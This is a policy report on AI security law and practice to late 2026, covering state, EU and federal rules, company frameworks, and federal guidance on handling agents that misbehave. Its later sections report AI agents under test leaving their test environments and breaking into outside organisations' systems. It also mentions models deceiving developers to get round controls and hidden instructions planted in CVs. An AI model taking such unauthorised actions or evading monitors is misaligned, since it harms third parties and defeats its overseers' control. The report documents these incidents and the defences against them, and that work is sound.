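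Section 1513 affects suppliers more directly. It requires the department to develop a framework for the digital and physical security of the AI it buys, including model weights. The department must then add the framework to its purchasing rules and its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses whether defence contractors protect sensitive data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department would have to comply. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against the benefits.

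These provisions differ from everything else in this section because a later president cannot cancel them. They also cover most of the money in federal AI contracts. By one count that Banerjee and Aarne cite, the Defense Department accounted for 95% of the potential value of those contracts in August 2023, with its own worth up to $4.3 billion. That figure is old and measures potential value rather than spending, but even a much smaller share would make the Pentagon the government's most important AI customer.

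However, a contractor has no obligations under section 1513 until the framework exists and appears in its contract. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report at least every 90 days on how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)). The bill suggests that the Pentagon still lacked much of this information. Suppliers would also have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk. The bill covers companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

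These are close to the questions Commerce wanted to ask every quarter under the 2023 order. The senators would attach them to contracts, which avoids the doubtful reliance on the Defense Production Act but leaves out developers that do not sell to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill also calls for voluntary guidance. The bill has not become law.

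### One supplier at three dates

The table uses the benefits agency's supplier as an example of what these instruments required in practice. It lists what the supplier had to show on the two points that matter most for a language model, along with the general form of each requirement.

| | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secure development | Signed form, under M-22-18 | Signed form; Trump had dropped the plan to put it in the purchasing rules | Whatever the agency chooses to ask for |
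| Protection of weights | No security form asked about it; developers of the largest models had reported to Commerce | No security form asked about it; the reports to Commerce had ended | Nothing, unless the agency writes it into the contract |
| Origin of training data | Nothing required on security grounds; NIST's advice was voluntary | The same | The same, although the agency may ask about training for other reasons |

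In mid-2024, the supplier would have signed the form and could have volunteered more. If the agency had asked how it protected the weights, the supplier could have found good answers in NIST's new companion, such as a log showing that no employee had opened the file directly. A careful supplier might also have provided a list of its main data sources and an estimate of the share with no known origin. Nobody could have rejected its product under M-22-18 for lacking either.

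The agency also had to follow OMB's testing rules, because its use of AI affects people's benefits, and it could ask the supplier about training data to meet those rules. But the rules mainly concern whether the model treats claimants fairly and works as intended, not whether it contains a hidden trigger.

Two presidents had signed orders on software security by mid-2025, but the paperwork required of suppliers had hardly changed. The bigger change came in January 2026, when the form suppliers had to complete became optional. If an agency now asks for a software bill of materials instead, it may learn little about the model. For cloud platforms, OMB advises agencies to request a list of the components in the running system, which would not show how the supplier trained the model or what data it used.

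The new paperwork that suppliers face in late 2026 concerns political neutrality. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to put Trump's "unbiased AI" principles into their contracts for language models. The Pentagon's version, issued in October 2026, makes the documentation a material part of the contract and gives suppliers 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Contracting officers may ask how the supplier trained and evaluated the model. A supplier can therefore be required to explain a slanted answer without having any general duty to say who can copy the model's weights.

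If the customer were an intelligence agency instead, NSPM-11's limits on disabling or changing the model would also apply, and the supplier should expect security terms based on the new baseline practices. A supplier that hosts the model in the cloud for civilian agencies must meet FedRAMP's deadlines for fixing flaws, but those deadlines apply to the software around the model and barely cover its weights or training data.

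### How many developers follow the guidance?

Nobody appears to have published data on how many developers follow SP 800-218A or whether following it makes their models safer. An outside scan cannot show whether an engineer can open a weights file. CISA's repository could have shown how many suppliers signed the general form, but not whether they complied with it.

There is little indirect evidence of whether companies follow NIST's framework. NIST invites organisations to submit versions adapted to particular uses, but in April 2026 it knew of none from outside NIST. That is a poor measure, because a company can follow the framework without writing its own version. Two industry bodies, CIS and SAFECode (2026), provide better evidence. In July, six months after OMB stopped requiring the form, they updated their joint guide to assessing software security, adding material on AI and keeping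 NIST's framework as its basis. The industry evidently still finds the framework useful, but the announcement gives no figures on how many companies use the guide.

Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran CISA's programme to make companies build security into their products, helped persuade hundreds of them to sign a pledge. It is easier to count those pledges than to count changes in practice. Zabierek and Lord have left the agency and started their own software safety organisation to continue the work, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

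## Which security duties bind AI developers whatever the White House does?

The security duties most likely to outlast an administration come from California, New York and the European Union, because a president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal state or European laws. These jurisdictions' laws mostly require developers to describe and follow their own protections, and the American fines are tiny relative to the size of the companies. Older federal laws on consumer protection and computer crime also apply to AI, although a president's appointees decide how strictly to enforce them.

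### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. Its full duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control.

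The framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how strong those practices must be. If a company's framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the company breaks the law when one engineer makes a copy alone, even if nothing leaks. The same copy would not break the law if the framework required only a password. A company can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

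Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state therefore receives some of the regular information that Commerce tried and failed to collect. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will not see them.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If spies copied a model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that clause. The duty is also limited when a model does the hacking. In summer 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*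 (2026). A hack by a model that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties, originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The table draws on the amending bill published by the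 New York State Senate (2026) and the text of SB 53.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Above 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Weight security | Publish and follow the company's own practices | The same, described "in detail" |
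| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |

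Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that attackers stole its weights and used the model to disable equipment at a hospital, injuring patients. The developer must report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If patients are still in danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 2 March.

The penalties are unlikely to deter developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the full duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine is less than one day's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both laws cover only large developers. In both states, the attorney general must sue to impose the main penalties, and New York's law creates no right for private citizens to sue.

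New York's law could still become the more demanding one, because it lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules and add reporting requirements, such as an account of what a company learned after an incident. The office can update these requirements as models change, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do the same. California's technology department must, however, recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

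The White House can narrow SB 53 through federal contracts, because the law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to disclose anything about a classified model, those terms would override the state's reporting duty. This affects only companies that sell to the government.

### What the European Union requires

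The EU AI Act sets security duties for suppliers of "high-risk" systems and developers of the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit decisions and running critical infrastructure. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires them to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, suppliers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. For example, a supplier of software that ranks job applicants would have to consider that an applicant might hide instructions in a CV.

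The act is less clear about how much protection is enough. It asks for an "appropriate" level, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions for both groups. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's own research service, pointed out that suppliers can partly make up for an insecure model by adding protections around it. For the hiring software, that might mean stripping hidden text from every CV before the model reads it. But the centre warned that some high-risk systems using emerging AI techniques might be unable to comply at all.

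On 8 July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, delaying the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments also repeat in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

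The amendments did not change the date for general-purpose models. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model and document adversarial testing, the act's term for red-teaming, before launching it. The testers can be the company's own staff or independent outsiders, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*.

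Developers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains this duty but does not impose it, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets through policies and access controls. The EU duty is wider than California's rule because it covers the building that houses the servers, and because the EU judges whether a company's protection is adequate as well as whether the company kept its own promise.

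A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to name the kinds of attacker they intend to resist, including outside criminals and their own insiders, and to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. They can skip these protections for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because stealing it would gain a thief little. Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator despite searching early.

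A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

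The European law can still be changed, despite its larger fines. The legislators who passed it in 2024 postponed much of it two years later, partly to help companies that have to comply with several EU laws at once. The postponement needed a Commission proposal, a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of national governments, which took months and left a public record, whereas Trump revoked the 2023 order with one signature on his first day back in office.

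### How a British code became a European standard

The United Kingdom has no AI statute of this kind and relies largely on existing regulators. In January 2025 its government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The code's 13 principles cover AI systems from design to the disposal of their data and models, including tracking where components came from, testing before release and supplying security updates.

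ETSI, a European standards body, turned the British code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a formal European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary, but buyers can use it more easily than government advice. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, for example, can add one line to its tender requiring suppliers to meet the standard. A Texas supplier that wants the sale must then comply, whatever the White House's policy. Insurers and large corporate customers can make the same demand.

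Britain has already turned parts of a voluntary security code into law for connected household devices. It published the code, which covers products such as cameras and smart speakers, in 2018, and ETSI based a European standard on it in 2020. Less than six years after the code was published, in April 2024, British law began enforcing some of the code's basic requirements, including a ban on universal default passwords. AI security may not follow the same path, because checking for a default password is much simpler than checking whether someone has poisoned a model's training data.

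Meeting EN 304 223 also does not automatically count as proof of compliance with the AI Act. A standard has that effect only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that meet a cited standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so such a standard matters much more to them.

### Consumer protection and computer crime

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has used that power against businesses that failed to take reasonable steps to secure customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to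 Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation focuses on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, including aggressive actions during testing.

This power complements the state laws, because the FTC could treat false statements in a security framework published in California as deception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a real hack. No statute or court has yet adopted that rule for AI agents in general.

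The law behind the FTC's investigation would survive any executive order, but the FTC might still end the case. Its chairman, Ferguson, sits on Trump's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, and a different chairman could drop the investigation. State attorneys general do not answer to the president. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the subpoenas, but their suit concerns the safety and mental health of young users more than the security of OpenAI's models.

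In the 2026 order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer access, identity fraud and wire fraud. According to Mondaq, the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may fit badly because its offences begin with the word "Whoever", so prosecutors have to link the access to a person. If a criminal tells an AI agent to make money and the agent chooses a target and breaks in by itself, the criminal can argue that the AI did the hacking.

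Identity fraud may be easier to prove in such cases. The statute covers misuse of "means of identification", which include voiceprints and electronic identification numbers. A criminal who gives an agent a stolen password, or has it imitate a real manager's voice to obtain a payment, could face prosecution for that act even if the agent did the rest.

These laws punish attackers and do little to make developers protect their own models. The anti-hacking law generally requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against a company whose model escaped a test by accident. The order's instruction changes only what prosecutors work on first, so hacking with AI would still be a crime if a later president reversed it.

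### How companies can avoid the duties

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for loopholes in the EU AI Act the way a red team looks for flaws in software. It studies "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A company might argue that its product falls outside the act, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or fit the product into a category with lighter duties. For example, a supplier of hiring software could have a person approve each ranking and then argue that the system has no real autonomy, but applicants are no safer if that person approves nearly everything.

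Companies have a financial incentive to avoid the act. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. But they found little documented avoidance of the act, which was new when they wrote, and relied mainly on cases from other fields. In one, Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, and then removed the rear seats.

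The AI security laws also have loopholes. Under the EU's new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A supplier that launches hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could sell it to private employers indefinitely without meeting Article 15. Such software must comply by 2 August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early and delay major improvements, including those to security.

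Developers can most easily avoid coverage under the California and New York laws by keeping a model's training below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Both laws count the operations in later fine-tuning, so building on an older model does not reset the total. For example, a run of 7 × 10^25 operations followed by 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. But neither law mentions the computing used to create training data. A developer could use a very large, covered model to write examples, then train a smaller, nearly as capable model on them with fewer than 10^26 operations. The smaller model might not be covered.

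A model can fall below the threshold in California's SB 53 without its developer trying to avoid the law, as most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models did. A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but its duties to publish a framework and report incidents concern only its frontier models. If thieves stole one of the world's most capable models and used it to injure people, the developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft. Europe's lower threshold probably covers many of the models that fall below California's.

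Both state laws also let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Companies must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is necessary, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them. The EU's duties apply only to models connected to the European market, so a developer could avoid them by keeping its strongest model out of Europe, though it would lose European customers.

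### One federal rule or many state laws

In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot strike down a state law. Agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to override (pre-empt) it.

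Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them in a budget bill and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower proposal, the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, but left in place laws on how people use AI and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal.

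The case for a single federal rule is serious. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so any state that regulates training in effect regulates it for the whole country. Fifty states could also require 50 different reports about the same incident. A federal regulator could use classified intelligence about who is trying to steal models. Congress could also give that regulator the power to stop a dangerous release, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

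The argument that state laws form a conflicting patchwork is weaker for frontier AI security than for AI law in general. New York copied most of California's wording, and the remaining differences are mainly in deadlines, filings and fees. A company that reports safety incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in state and foreign rules that developers should publish safety frameworks.

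Opponents of the override worry that these duties will disappear before anything replaces them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as quoted by ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that the override as written would do more harm than good.

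Timing is a reason to side with the opponents of cancelling the state laws. Commerce never finished its reporting rule under the 2023 order. If Congress cancelled the state laws at once and left an agency to write the replacement, developers could go a year or more without either in force. The state laws are weak, with small fines and standards that companies write for themselves, but they are the only general security duties that American law currently imposes on developers that sell nothing to the government. Congress could keep them as a minimum and add federal duties, which would mean some extra paperwork for companies.

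### The bills of autumn 2026

Obernolte and Trahan divided their draft among several House committees. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would have had Commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Two other proposals dealt more directly with runaway systems, according to WLRN. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, proposing a permanent ban on "superintelligence". Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

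By December the most serious proposals no longer called for overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which Congress has passed. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main control |
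|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

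Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That would be a change for developers, who would then know which law required the review. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

AI companies are lobbying too. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. In June 2026 Commerce used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models in one evening. A law that required more proof before officials could act might well slow them down, but it might also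 give the company the written reasons it lacked in June.

The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of these proposals, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, and developers would still have to follow the state laws until then.

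## What do AI companies do when nothing compels them?

Leading AI companies do much security work that no law or order requires, but they do it unevenly and are often slow to tell outsiders when something goes wrong. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and by the end of 2024 the average signatory could show that it had kept about half of them. In the summer of 2026, developers learned that models under test had entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work and rebuilt their test environments about two months before federal agencies published advice on such incidents.

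### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, three months before Biden issued his executive order on AI. Eight more companies joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the order as building on the commitments.

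Four of the eight commitments concerned security: testing models before release, sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies, protecting unreleased model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The others included labelling AI-generated images and publishing what a model can and cannot do. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the best one a company had already produced, so a company could release weaker models without testing them and still meet the commitments.

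Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

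The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored poorly on red-teaming, averaging 35%, and worse on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The paper's results table has an average of 23% for weights because it shows Palantir with full marks, but the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero. The counts below follow the text.

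| Promise | Companies, out of 16, with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Secure storage of model weights | 4 |
| Access to weights only for staff who need it | 3 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

These figures measure what companies disclosed, and their actual practice may be better. Publishing details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, and the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to guard. But each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so a company can evidently disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without revealing how it works.

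Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed their behavior. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every danger on the list.

### The frameworks that companies write for themselves

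A safety framework is a company's published plan describing which dangerous abilities it will look for and what protections it will add when a model reaches a given level. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, but several had already done so by choice. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and has since revised the rules it set for itself.

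OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked the 2023 order. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. When a model reaches the High level for hacking, OpenAI must add security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

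In 2025, OpenAI strengthened its framework by starting to publish separate reports on whether its safeguards worked. It also weakened the framework by reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI judged that the overall level of risk had not risen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biden's order had never required such a framework, and the clause was about competitors, so there is little reason to attribute the clause to the order's revocation.

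The gap at the Critical level became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better encryption of the weights (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By November it was offering GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model that it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). OpenAI had worked out its response to the Critical level after its models began to reach it.

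In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code. It keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. This probably gives the company more freedom to change the voluntary document, because California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53.

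### When models under test entered other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and other disclosures followed. The table lists the main cases from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and the companies' own accounts.

| Developer | What its models entered | When | Made public | How it came to light |
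|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Hugging Face had reported an intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | One company | Not stated | 5 August | Meta disclosed it |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September | Google confirmed it after a newspaper's inquiry |
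| OpenAI | An Australian portal for health statistics | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |

OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the intrusion, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken too long. In a few other cases, researchers at the evaluation lab Transluce reported attempted break-ins before any company did.

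A count by Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, suggests that such delays are normal. It found 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

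The 70 days run from an agent's first action, so they include the time before anyone noticed, which can be long. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's earliest incident happened in April, about three months before it began searching its records on 23 July. It identified three incidents by the next day, tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

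Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a fourth incident. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of that kind (Infosecurity Magazine). So a developer that reports no incidents may have had none, or may not have searched thoroughly.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests in which its strongest models use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.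 If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A test that needs 10,000 chip-hours would need about 2,000 more for the monitors. No agency required this monitoring, which uses a lot of computing for a company short of chips.

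Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. It paused cybersecurity tests by outside partners, moved its own riskiest tests to stronger isolation and built a program that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment and alerts a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also set conditions for outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with weakened safeguards. By default, they must run cybersecurity tests without internet access, check the isolation before each test and tell the model what it may and may not touch. They must also monitor every run continuously, with a program that alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of bounds. These conditions matter because an outside security company, Irregular, had run the tests behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

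Anthropic also gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, eight weeks to investigate. It gave METR access to transcripts and employees, and allowed the employees to share confidential information (Anthropic). No American law then required Anthropic to do this much.

These changes did not end the problem at OpenAI. On 20 September another of its models got out of its test environment, according to the blogger thezvi's *What Also Happened*. On 26 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models (Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*), and two days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. By November it was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, according to OpenAI's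 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

thezvi's verdict is that OpenAI had been negligent before July and has since become much better at stopping work when something goes wrong, but is still slow to disclose. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, and it largely left them to decide whether to name themselves. That protects organisations that do not want publicity, but it also means that the public depends on OpenAI's anonymous summaries.

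### The ten federal practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that misbehave during training or testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. They define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become an incident.

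Suppose a developer leaves an agent running over a weekend to repair a large program inside a closed test network, and the agent gets into a supplier's live server.

Before the weekend, the developer should have given the agent only the access the repair needed, on single-use machines. The network should have allowed connections only to listed addresses, through a monitored gateway. Engineers should pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved, and should assume that agents will often find mistakes in the setup. Senior managers should approve the run only after a structured risk assessment.

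For detection, the developer should define the agent's limits and monitor its reasoning, its actions, and the machines and network it uses. It can also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. The agent must not be able to reach the monitoring system or its logs, and the developer should red-team the monitors too.

When an alarm goes off, the system should automatically stop the agent and pause similar ones. Staff should then revoke any passwords or keys the agent obtained and preserve the weights, test environment and logs. People should verify the main facts. If they use AI to help, at least one model should come from a different family, because a closely related model might share the agent's faults.

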